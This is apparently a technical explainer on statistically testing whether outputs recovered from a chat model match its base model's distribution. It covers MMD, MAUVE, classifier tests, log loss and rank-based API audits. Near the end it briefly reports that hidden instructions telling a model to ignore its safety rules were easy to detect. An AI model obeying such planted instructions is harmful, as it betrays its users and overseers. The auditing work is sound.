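A user who wants 20 random numbers can make 20 calls or ask for 20 numbers in one response. In separate calls, the model starts from the same probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ each time. In a list, the model sees what it has already written:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x_{\text{list}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x_{\text{list}}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

When a chat model writes a list in a single call, it can balance each new item against the earlier ones. A model that always answers 7 in separate calls may write 7, 2, 9, 4 in a list because it avoids numbers it has just used.

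West and Potts asked the Llama models for ten integers from 0 to 10. Counted together, the numbers from three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models were spread more evenly than the base model's. But the tuned models' lists most often had no repeats, which would happen in only about one in 650 lists of random draws. Random lists most often have three repeats, and so did the base models' lists. Checking only the overall frequencies would make those three tuned models look better than the base, even though the missing repeats show that they used a different process.

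Jang and colleagues found the same kind of construction in GPT-4o when they asked for lists that followed a stated distribution. For an even choice from 1 to 5, the distance from the target was 0.60 for lists of one item, 0.24 for two items and zero for five. When they compared ten lists of 20 items for each target, the lists had almost the same items in the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The 200 answers in those ten lists are therefore close to one list of 20 repeated ten times.

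Coin flips offer a simple way to detect this. Suppose a model writes 100 flips in one response, and count the *switches*, the places where heads follows tails or tails follows heads. There are 99 neighbouring pairs. If the flips are fair and independent, each pair has a one-half chance of being a switch, so the expected number is

$$99 \times 0.5 = 49.5$$

with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{99 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 5. A list with 65 switches is about three standard deviations too high. Fair, independent flips would produce that many only about once in 800 lists, even though the list might contain exactly 50 heads. GPT-4o's lists of coin flips in Jang and colleagues' experiment tended to alternate. Their correlation between neighbouring flips, $-0.49$, would correspond to about 74 switches in 100 flips.

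If a coin has probability $p$ of heads, the expected number of switches between heads and tails in 100 independent flips is $99 \times 2p(1-p)$, so 100 separate calls that give heads 85% of the time should have about 25 switches. If 100 answers presented as independent calls contain 65 switches, they probably came from one list.

The tester should count switches in the base model's lists as well as the recovered ones. A base model also generates each flip with the earlier ones in its context, and it was trained on text in which people invent "random" sequences and avoid repeats, so it may switch more often than a fair coin would. If its lists average 58 switches, a recovered model that averages 49.5 matches a fair coin but not the base model.

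### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Chat models can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five stated targets with ten different prompts. With a plain request for one answer per call, the distribution of answers was 0.52 from the target on average. They also told the model about its bias, showed it 20 examples and had it reason step by step, but no prompt that produced one answer per call brought the distance below 0.43. When they asked for a list of 20 examples or for the probabilities themselves, the average distance fell to 0.03. All five of the other chat models also described the distributions better than they sampled from them.

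One of the failed prompts told the model to draw a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.70 and B otherwise. The model followed the rule in every call, but it only chose numbers between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The procedure would have worked if a program had drawn the number.

The 0.03 came from an easy test, because the prompt contained the right percentages and the model only had to restate them. Survey questions are harder. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from a US opinion survey and asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered. Its estimates were on average 0.22 from the real results. When they had it answer each question as 100 different people, one call per person, the resulting distribution was 0.46 away. So the model's estimates contained some information about the distribution that its separate answers did not reflect.

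But those estimates are of the American public's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a chat model can describe its base model's probabilities, which may be quite different.

### What Verbalized Sampling restores

Zhang and colleagues built Verbalized Sampling on this ability to describe. It involves asking the model for several responses and their probabilities. In their explanation, a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and which response is typical depends on what the user asks for. If the user asks for one joke, the typical response is the best-known joke. For several jokes, it is a list that treats them equally, and for jokes with probabilities, it should resemble the distribution the model learned in pre-training.

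The method does produce more variety. The table shows average diversity scores across their models, based on how different the responses were in meaning.

| Task | One response per call | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also found the outputs more varied, and the quality of the poems stayed about the same, which is enough for many users. But most of the gain came from asking for a list. Adding the probabilities accounted for about 40% of the gain for stories but only 11% for jokes.

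*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 78%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. However, this test measures how many of the possible answers a method finds, and a method can find them all without giving them the right probabilities.

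The best evidence that Verbalized Sampling recovers a pre-training distribution is still Zhang and colleagues' comparison of US state names with their frequencies in training text. But the frequency of "California" in all text isn't the probability that a base model continues a particular prompt with "California". Individual responses may also be far from those frequencies. One example in the paper gives California a probability of 0.25, Alaska 0.17 and South Dakota 0.11, although ordinary text surely mentions California far more than twice as often as South Dakota.

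A stated distribution may also differ from the base model's for other reasons. If the question is about a coin, a chat model can give the textbook answer of one half regardless of what its base model would write. For longer texts, the stated numbers can't be the probabilities of the texts themselves. In another example from the paper, a short story about a bear has a stated probability of 0.12. If a base model's average log loss is 2 nats per token, the probability of one particular 100-token story is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. At best, 0.12 is the probability of stories of that general kind.

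Even a base model's descriptions differ from its samples. Jang and colleagues found that when the Llama 3.1 8B base model listed 20 answers at once, the lists were closer to all five stated targets than its separate answers were. For the target that put most of its probability on 1 and 5, the distance was 0.17 for the lists and 0.33 for the separate answers. A chat model could therefore match its base model's description perfectly and still have the wrong distribution across independent calls.

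Verbalized Sampling also lets a user ask for responses with probabilities below an adjustable threshold, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower thresholds gave more diversity. As with temperature, a tester could probably adjust the threshold until the diversity score equals the base model's. In a fairer test, the tester fixes the prompt's wording and the threshold in advance, uses a program to draw responses according to their stated probabilities, and compares their frequencies with those from independent calls to the base model.

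### Did changing the prompt add structure or noise?

Changing the prompt from call to call can also add variety. For the survey questions, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description. The average distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase had little effect.

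That improvement could still have come from added noise, which also tends to bring a collapsed model closer to a varied target. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave nearly as much improvement per nat of added entropy (0.21, compared with 0.27 for the prompt changes), though it added much less entropy in total. Jang and colleagues therefore ran three checks for structure.

The first check was for differences between groups. Noise would affect simulated Democrats and Republicans alike and tend to blur any difference between them. The two groups gave detectably different answers on 27 of 50 questions before the prompt changes and on 33 afterwards.

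The next test compared the gap between the simulated parties with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans on 25 questions with enough data. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of gaps in the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. The sample is small, but this test is more informative than the group count because a method can create differences that don't exist in the real population.

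Lastly, they looked at which distribution the answers moved towards. With varied prompts, Qwen3 8B's answers went from 0.51 to 0.29 away from the distribution the model described when asked directly, and ended 0.36 from an even distribution. Qwen2.5 7B's answers ended 0.38 from its described distribution and 0.45 from an even one. The fact that both models' answers ended closer to the described distribution than to an even one is better evidence of structure than the drop from 0.51, although the margins are modest.

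The tester can adapt all three checks to base-model recovery by replacing the survey results with base samples. For the surname prompt, suppose the base model writes "Tanaka" in 1% of runs, but in 15% when the sentence says the school is in Osaka. A recovered model that writes it in 5% of runs in both cases has added variety without following the context. If the share rises, the tester can check whether it rises about as much as in the base model, and whether the shares of other common names change in the same direction as in the base model. For the names the base model produced, the tester can then measure whether the recovered model's shares are closer to the base model's shares or to an even split.

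## Measuring the distance between two sets of samples

A tester can compare coin flips and surnames by counting, because the same answers keep coming up. Longer texts almost never repeat, so two sets of 200 stories from the same base model will almost certainly have none in common, and the total variation distance calculated from the counts will be 1.

A useful comparison therefore has to count partial similarity. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tried to distinguish a chat model from a copy with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a form of *quantization*. A test based on exact matches detected the change in 5% of trials, no more than the allowed false-alarm rate, while a test that counted matching tokens position by position detected it in 93%. Exact matching is still the right choice when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare how often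 models pick each tool from a short list, where enough samples will reveal any difference.

### The two-sample test

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same distribution. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the base texts and the recovered texts come from the same distribution. This assumption is the *null hypothesis*.
2. Choose a statistic that grows as the two sets become less alike, and calculate it.
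3. Shuffle the labels "base" and "recovered" among the texts and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the statistic was at least as large as it was originally. This share is the *p-value*.

Under the null hypothesis the labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make no systematic difference. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly report a difference in about 5% of comparisons between identical models. The *power* of the test is the chance of detecting a real difference. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of texts and the choice of statistic.

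The tester should shuffle labels only among texts from the same prompt, so that differences between prompts don't affect the result. The texts also have to be independent, so with a method such as Verbalized Sampling the tester should use only one text from each call.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a common choice of statistic. It needs a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores how similar two texts are. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a base text should be about as similar to a recovered text as to another base text. With $y$ and $y'$ standing for base texts and $z$ and $z'$ for recovered ones, the definition is

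$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs of different texts. Gao and colleagues mainly used the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token:

$$k(y, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

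Suppose the base model wrote "She wept quietly", "She laughed loudly" and "He laughed quietly", and the recovered model wrote "She smiled warmly", "She smiled softly" and "She smiled warmly". Every pair of base texts matches in one position, so their average is 1. The recovered pairs match in two, two and three positions, for an average of 7/3. There are nine pairs with one text from each set. Six of them match only on "She" and three don't match at all, so the average is 2/3. The result is

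$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 + \tfrac{7}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$$

There are ten ways to divide the six texts into two groups of three. The original division gives the highest value, the next highest is 0.33, and the average of all ten is zero. The p-value is therefore 1/10. Although the recovered texts are plainly repetitive, the tester can't reject the null hypothesis at 0.05, because ten divisions can't give a p-value below 0.1.

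The Hamming kernel can miss large differences because it compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. Suppose a base model writes "He wept" half the time and "She laughed" the other half, while a recovered model writes only "He laughed" and "She wept", equally often. The two models never write the same text, but the MMD between them is zero. The kernel can also exaggerate small differences. "She wept quietly" and "Then she wept quietly" don't match in any position, because the extra word shifts all the others.

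A kernel that counts all shared substrings would detect any difference given enough samples. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it was very slow to compute and had less power than the Hamming kernel when there were few samples.

Other tests lose more information by first reducing each text to a number. *You've Changed* (2025) compares one linguistic feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This is simple to run, but it can miss differences in how the two sets combine features. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares the entropy of two collections of documents, so it couldn't distinguish the toy base model from its reversed version.

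MMD² also makes partial progress look larger than it is. For a mixture of base and chat texts in which a fraction $\lambda$ are chat texts, MMD² is $\lambda^2$ times the chat model's value. A half-and-half mixture would therefore appear to be 75% of the way back to the base model. Taking the square root gives the correct figure of 50%.

### What Model Equality Testing can detect

Gao and colleagues built their test for people who use language models hosted by a company and can't see whether the company has altered the model. They took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and had each model write about ten continuations of each extract, up to 50 tokens long. Some of the models had quantized weights, and others added a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against these changes.

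The test could also detect small amounts of fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, or 42 small updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts were from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One service failed every test. Its three published continuations of a reference to a book of interviews all gave St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year, while samples from the released weights varied.

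This sensitivity makes a yes-or-no answer less useful for judging recovery. A prompt or sampling rule is unlikely to restore the base distribution exactly, so with enough texts the test will reject nearly every method, including very good ones. The size of the distance is more informative. For example, Gao and colleagues estimated that the failing service's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the released weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The tester can interpret a recovery method's distance in the same way, by comparing it with the distances for the four controls.

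*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the same statistic, with 25 prompts and ten samples per prompt, to rank a model's possible parents by distance. A tester can similarly measure the distance between the recovered outputs and those of several base models. If outputs recovered from a Llama chat model are closer to the Qwen base model's outputs than to the Llama base model's, the method has probably produced generic web-like text. If they are closer to the Llama base model's, that is only modest evidence of recovery, because Gao and colleagues found that even the chat models in a family tend to write alike.

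Much of the recent work aims instead to detect any change in a model as cheaply as possible. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. They run the model at its lowest temperature, where even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. This costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text. But a broken tie doesn't show whether the change was small or large, and at the lowest temperature the model produces only its top tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also uses only the first token and requires access to the model's probabilities.

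### MAUVE

The Hamming kernel treats "She wept" and "She cried" as no more alike than "She wept" and "She voted". One solution is to compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers from inside a language model that tend to be similar for similar texts. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used measure of this kind.

Their method embeds every text with GPT-2 Large, pools the embeddings from both sets and clusters them. It then computes the share of each set that falls in each cluster. This turns two collections of long texts into two short lists of probabilities, $P$ for the base model and $Q$ for the recovered outputs.

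MAUVE compares the lists using KL divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting samples of one distribution with the probabilities of another:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P(j) \ln \frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$$

This is infinite if the recovered model never writes a text in some cluster where the base model does. To avoid that, the method compares each list with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, and plots the points

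$$\left(e^{-c\,KL(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,KL(P \| R_\lambda)}\right)$$

for all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $c$ is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under this *divergence curve*, and a score of 1 means that the two lists are identical.

The two coordinates measure different failures. $KL(Q \| R_\lambda)$ rises when the recovered model often produces kinds of text that the base model rarely writes, as a poor imitation might. $KL(P \| R_\lambda)$ rises when the recovered model misses kinds of text that the base model writes, as a collapsed model would. The score is the area under the curve and combines both, so the curve is more useful for seeing which failure a method has.

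Pillutla and colleagues used human text as the reference, and top-p sampling generally scored closer to it than unmodified sampling did. A test of recovery has to use base samples as the reference instead, because a truncated model could score better than the base model against human text. The method also needs many samples. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 texts for each setting. If 200 texts from each model were spread over 500 clusters, most clusters would contain one text or none.

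Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, showed that clusters are a poor substitute for the full distribution. The divergence between two distributions over texts has two parts:

$$KL_{\text{texts}} = KL_{\text{clusters}} + KL_{\text{within clusters}}$$

MAUVE leaves out the second part. In the toy example, suppose "laughed" and "sang" form a cheerful cluster and the other three words form an unhappy one, with base model probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. A recovered model that writes only "laughed" and "wept", with those same probabilities, gets a perfect score but is 0.30 from the base model in total variation distance. Real text shows a similar problem: Pimentel and colleagues found that the probability of a text's cluster was negatively correlated with the probability the generating model gave to the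 text itself.

Pimentel and colleagues also edited human texts to find out what the clusters capture. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the score, and the edited texts still scored better than ordinary text from GPT-2 XL. Shuffling the words, or swapping the first halves of different texts, changed the score much more. So the clusters seem to reflect syntax and coherence more than surface details. But when they formed the clusters from general web text, the clusters predicted a text's topic or author poorly. A recovered model could therefore get a high MAUVE score while writing about different subjects from its base model.

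The choice of embedding also matters. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results when simple counts of word sequences replace embeddings. A tester should choose the embedding model and number of clusters before looking at any recovered outputs.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

The tester can train a classifier to find the differences, rather than choose a kernel or an embedding. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure in which the tester labels each text by its source, shuffles the texts, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%.

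With $n$ held-out texts, half from each source, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$. For 200 held-out texts this is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% is evidence of a difference at the 0.05 level.

The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. If $a$ is the classifier's true accuracy on balanced sets, then

$$TV \geq 2a - 1$$

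For the toy base model and the uniform candidate, the best classifier guesses "base" for "laughed" and "wept" and "recovered" for the other three words. It is right 70% of the time on base samples and 60% on uniform ones, an average of 65%, which gives a distance of 0.30. A weaker classifier would give a smaller estimate of the distance, so low accuracy may mean either that the distributions are close or that the classifier is bad.

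In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish chat models from their quantized copies. Even with 10,000 training texts from each version, accuracy stayed around 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% on texts from different models. Yet the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models in almost every trial, with only 250 texts from each version.

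The two experiments used different prompts and temperatures, but another likely reason is that these classifiers judge one text at a time, while MMD compares many continuations of the same prompt. If a collapsed model always continues "She opened the letter and" with the same ordinary paragraph, nothing in that paragraph shows that the model has written it 200 times. A classifier could learn to recognise the paragraph, but that wouldn't help with a new prompt. For a recovery check, the tester should show the classifier several continuations of a prompt at once, and split the data by prompt so that memorised paragraphs don't help it.

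*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that classifier tests are unsuitable for small datasets, since the texts used for training can't also count towards the result. The tests also have low power because accuracy records only whether each guess was right. A high accuracy can also have a trivial cause, such as one model ending every text with a line break. Reading the texts that the classifier was most certain about often reveals such a cause.

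### Working out the noise floor

In the toy case, the tester can calculate the noise floor directly. With $n$ draws in each of two base sets, the average distance between them is approximately

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi n}}$$

For the five base probabilities, the values of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ are 0.490, 0.458, 0.357, 0.300 and 0.218, which add up to 1.823. Dividing by $\sqrt{200\pi}$, or 25.07, gives 0.073. Individual comparisons vary around that average, and about one in 20 will give 0.12 or more.

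| Draws in each set | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

Halving the noise floor takes four times as many samples. The floor also rises with the number of possible answers, and is nearly 0.4 for 100 equally likely integers with 200 draws in each set. MMD² averages zero if the tester leaves out pairs of a text with itself, but individual results still vary, so the tester needs to know their range.

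There is no simple formula for long texts, so the tester has to draw many pairs of base sets and calculate the distance between the sets in each pair. These runs should use the same hardware and software as the real comparison, because some apparent differences between a base model and a recovered one may come from the servers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that rounding errors depend on the equipment and on how many requests a server is handling. It cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of one prompt, even though it always chose the most likely token.

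### Why finding no difference does not prove a match

A high p-value may mean that the distributions match or that the test had too little power. Gao and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B show how much power depends on the number of samples. They compared texts character by character, which is necessary when two models use different tokens.

| Change to the model | Detected with 10 texts per prompt | Detected with 50 texts per prompt |
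|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 30% | 96% |
| None (false alarms) | 5% | 7% |

With ten texts per prompt, the test would usually have failed to distinguish the 8-bit model from the original. A tester could therefore make a recovery method more likely to pass by collecting fewer samples.

Power also varies between models. With ten texts per prompt and a comparison of tokens, the test detected 8-bit weights in 79% of trials for Llama 3 8B but only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Cai and colleagues also found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models. A tester should therefore measure power on the models they are checking by running the test on mixtures of base and chat texts. If the test can't detect a mixture with 20% chat texts, passing it doesn't rule out an error of that size.

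### Setting a tolerated distance

Since an exact match is unlikely and impossible to prove from samples, the tester should decide in advance how large a distance is acceptable. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built this tolerance, $\epsilon$, into their test. They score each output for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' scores is at most $\epsilon$. In effect, the tester starts with 1 unit of money, bets against this hypothesis as each batch of outputs arrives, and rejects it once the money reaches 20 units. The tester can check after every batch without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

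That approach suits an auditor who needs evidence before accusing a company of changing its model. A claim of recovery should carry the burden of proof itself, so the null hypothesis should be that the recovered outputs are at least $\epsilon$ from the base model's. Statisticians call this an *equivalence test*, and a small sample makes it harder for a method to pass.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, which helps in choosing $\epsilon$. If the distance is at most 0.10, the probability of any event, such as the woman in the story being unhappy, is off by at most 10 percentage points. This may be close enough for common outcomes, but it would also allow "fainted" to disappear completely.

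Suppose the tester sets $\epsilon$ at 0.10 for the toy model. The chat model is 0.57 from the base, so a mixture with 17.5% chat texts is 0.10 away. The tester compares many sets from this mixture with base sets and sets the pass mark at the distance that only 5% of the comparisons fall below. With 200 draws in each set, the pass mark is about 0.06, and even a perfect recovery would fail more than half the time because its distance averages 0.07. With 2,000 draws, the pass mark is about 0.075, and a perfect recovery almost always passes because its distance averages 0.02.

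The pass mark depends somewhat on how the outputs differ from the base, so the tester should also make mixtures with high-temperature and imitation samples and use the strictest result.

For long texts, the tester can't measure total variation distance directly, but can define the tolerance using a mixture of base and chat texts. For example, the tester might require the recovered outputs to be closer to the base model's outputs, on the chosen measure, than a mixture of 90% base texts and 10% chat texts is. The tester should use enough texts that a fresh set of base samples would pass at least nine times out of ten.

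## Comparing token probabilities and calibration

When a tester has only text, sampling noise hides small differences between models. Comparing token probabilities removes most of this noise, because two identical models give the same text the same probability every time, apart from small rounding differences between servers.

The available tests depend on which model reveals its probabilities.

| What the tester has | What the tester can measure |
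|---|---|
| Text from both models | Counts and two-sample tests |
| Base probabilities and recovered text | Log loss of recovered samples under the base model; rank-based uniformity test |
| Recovered probabilities and base text | Log loss of base samples under the recovered model |
| Probabilities from both models | KL divergence in both directions; entropy and logit gaps at each token |
| Base probabilities and control of the recovered model's random seed | How often both models pick the same token |

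The case in the second row is common, because a base model may be public while the chat model is available only through an interface that returns text. It also applies to Verbalized Sampling, even when the chat model's weights are public, because the tester can't easily determine how likely the whole method is to produce a given text.

The last row relies on how most serving software chooses tokens. A model gives every token a raw score, called a *logit*, and the software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the same noise, so any difference in the chosen tokens must come from the logits. Karvonen and colleagues found that two runs of the same unmodified model agreed on over 98% of tokens, and that 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. This comparison is useful for checking recovered weights, but not for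 prompting methods, because they change the text the model reads.

### Scoring in both directions

*Log loss* measures how badly a model predicts a set of texts. If the texts come from a distribution $p$ and the model gives them probabilities $q$, the average log loss is

$$L(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

A model's log loss on its own samples equals its entropy, which is 1.39 nats for the toy base model. Any other model has a higher average log loss on the base model's samples, and the excess is the KL divergence:

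$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = L(p, q) - H(p)$$

The uniform model gives every word a probability of 0.20, so its log loss is always $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, which is 0.22 more than the base model's average. The reversed model gives "laughed", the base model's most likely word, a probability of only 0.05, so its log loss on that word is 3.00 nats. Its average log loss is 2.34 nats, 0.95 more than the base model's.

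The tester can also score the recovered samples under the base model. This table gives the scores in both directions, with the excess over the sampled model's own entropy in brackets.

| Candidate | Base samples scored by the candidate | Candidate's samples scored by the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.39 (0) | 1.39 (0) |
| Uniform | 1.61 (0.22) | 1.86 (0.25) |
| Reversed | 2.34 (0.95) | 2.34 (0.95) |
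| Collapsed | 5.93 (4.54) | 0.92 (0.80) |

The collapsed row uses the sharpened model's exact probabilities, because the rounded zeros would make the log loss infinite.

Scoring base samples under the recovered model reveals missing continuations. Suppose a method recovers the base distribution except that it never writes "sang". The first base sample that contains "sang" has an infinite log loss. Scoring the recovered model's samples under the base shows a difference of only 0.05 nats, because everything the recovered model writes is normal for the base.

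Scoring recovered samples under the base model reveals continuations that the base model would rarely write. Suppose a method follows the base distribution in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it writes an offer of help that the base model would produce once in a million runs. The average log-probability of base samples is only 0.11 nats lower under this recovered model than under the base model, because the recovered model can still produce everything the base model writes. The average log-probability of recovered samples is 1.06 nats lower under the base model than under the recovered model.

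In the second direction, the target is the log loss of the base model's own samples, and a lower result is a sign of collapse. The collapsed model's samples have a log loss of 0.92 under the base model, compared with 1.39 for the base model's own samples, because "laughed" is the easiest word to predict. A tester who treated low log loss as success would therefore prefer the collapsed model to a perfect recovery.

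Even a result of 1.39 can be a coincidence. A model that behaved like the collapsed model in two-thirds of runs and like the reversed model in the rest would score 1.40. Subtracting the recovered model's own entropy would expose this, but the tester needs the model's probabilities to do that. A tester who has only its text should look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

When both models' probabilities are available, a modest number of samples is enough. With 200 base samples, the standard error of the uniform model's score of 0.22 is about 0.04, and a perfect recovery would score exactly zero on any sample. For a one-word answer, the tester can add up the terms directly instead of sampling.

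For longer texts, the KL divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small errors build up. A recovered model that is 0.05 nats away per token is 5 nats away over 100 tokens. A report should say which of these two figures it gives. To connect KL divergence to a tolerated distance, the tester can use Pinsker's inequality:

$$TV \leq \sqrt{KL/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.10. Over 100 tokens, that allows an average of only 0.0002 nats per token. A low divergence is sufficient for a small distance but not necessary. The model that never writes "sang" has an infinite divergence in one direction, yet its total variation distance from the base is just 0.05.

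### Entropy and logit gaps

A tester with access to both models' token probabilities can check for remaining collapse. The tester runs both models on the same text, generated by the base model, and records the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities at every position. Low entropy in the recovered model where the base model's entropy is high suggests that some of the chat model's collapse remains.

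A second sign is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals the log of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 = \ln(p_1/p_2)$$

The toy base model's gap is $\ln(0.40/0.30)$, or 0.29, and the collapsed model's is 3.57. The gap shows how close a choice was even when sampling returns the same token in all 200 calls, as it did for GPT-4o in Jang and colleagues' tests with stated distributions.

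A matching gap between the top two token probabilities is weak evidence of recovery, for the same reason that matching entropy is. The reversed model also has a gap of 0.29, but its two most likely words are "sang" and "fainted". A better test is to check whether the same tokens rank first and second at each position, and then compare the gaps.

Calibration can also worsen as a text gets longer. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs, and tracked the entropy of the continuations for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the texts grew longer, although the models' log loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly. One explanation is that a model occasionally generates something odd, which then becomes part of the context and makes its later predictions less certain.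 On articles and stories, the gap between entropy and log loss grew almost as much for larger models as for smaller ones.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss on human text, so the tuned models were more stable but covered less of what people write. In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below log loss. A recovered model's entropy should therefore rise over the course of the generated text, as the base model's does. If it matches the base model's for the first 50 tokens and then stays flat while the base model's rises, part of the tuning is still in place. An average over short samples would not show this.

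### The rank-based uniformity test

The next test needs probabilities only from the base model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed it to check whether a company is really serving the model it advertises. For a recovery check, the base model takes the place of the advertised model:

1. Choose 100 prompts. For each one, draw one response from the recovered model and 100 from the base model.
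2. Have the base model read every response. At each token, list all possible tokens from most to least likely and find the position of the one that appears. The response's score is the average logarithm of these positions.
3. For each prompt, find the share of base responses that score lower than the recovered response. This share is the recovered response's *rank*. If scores tie, a random number decides where within the tie it falls.
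4. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the recovered model follows the base distribution, its response is one more draw from that distribution and is equally likely to take any rank among the base samples. In the toy case, "laughed" has the lowest score and makes up 40% of the base samples, so it gets a random rank between 0 and 0.40. "Wept" gets one between 0.40 and 0.70, "frowned" between 0.70 and 0.85, "fainted" between 0.85 and 0.95, and "sang" between 0.95 and 1. The ranks of draws from the base model are then spread evenly between 0 and 1.

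The collapsed model has 97% of its ranks below 0.40. The uniform model has 20% of its ranks above 0.95, where there should be 5%, and the reversed model has 40% there. Plotting the ranks therefore helps to show what went wrong, since too many low ranks suggest collapse, while too many high ranks suggest noise or an exaggerated imitation of strange text.

Zhu and colleagues measure unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With $n$ ranks sorted from the lowest, $r_1$, to the highest, $r_n$, it is

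$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Five ranks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are as evenly spread as possible and give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.017. Ranks of 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, which the collapsed model could easily produce, give 0.58. With five prompts, identical models would exceed about 0.44 in only 5% of tests.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the dishonest company answered some share of requests with a different model, and they averaged the chance of detection over every share from none to all. For Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights, the average was 0.39 for their test and 0.21 for a character-based version of the Hamming test. A test that pooled the same scores but ignored which prompt each came from averaged only 0.02, so comparing responses to the same prompt seems to account for much of their test's power. Hidden instructions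 that told a model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 or higher, but no test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

The rank-based test is also less sensitive than the Hamming test to trivial formatting differences. One service left out the space at the start of each response, and the Hamming test flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the Hamming test flagged it in 21% of trials. The rank-based test flagged it in 19% without any correction. These experiments used temperature 0.5 and responses of at most 30 tokens, so a tester who samples at temperature 1 should measure the test's power again, using mixtures of base and chat texts.

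Two responses with the same average log position get the same score, even if their meanings are very different, so a method could move probability between them and the score would not detect it.

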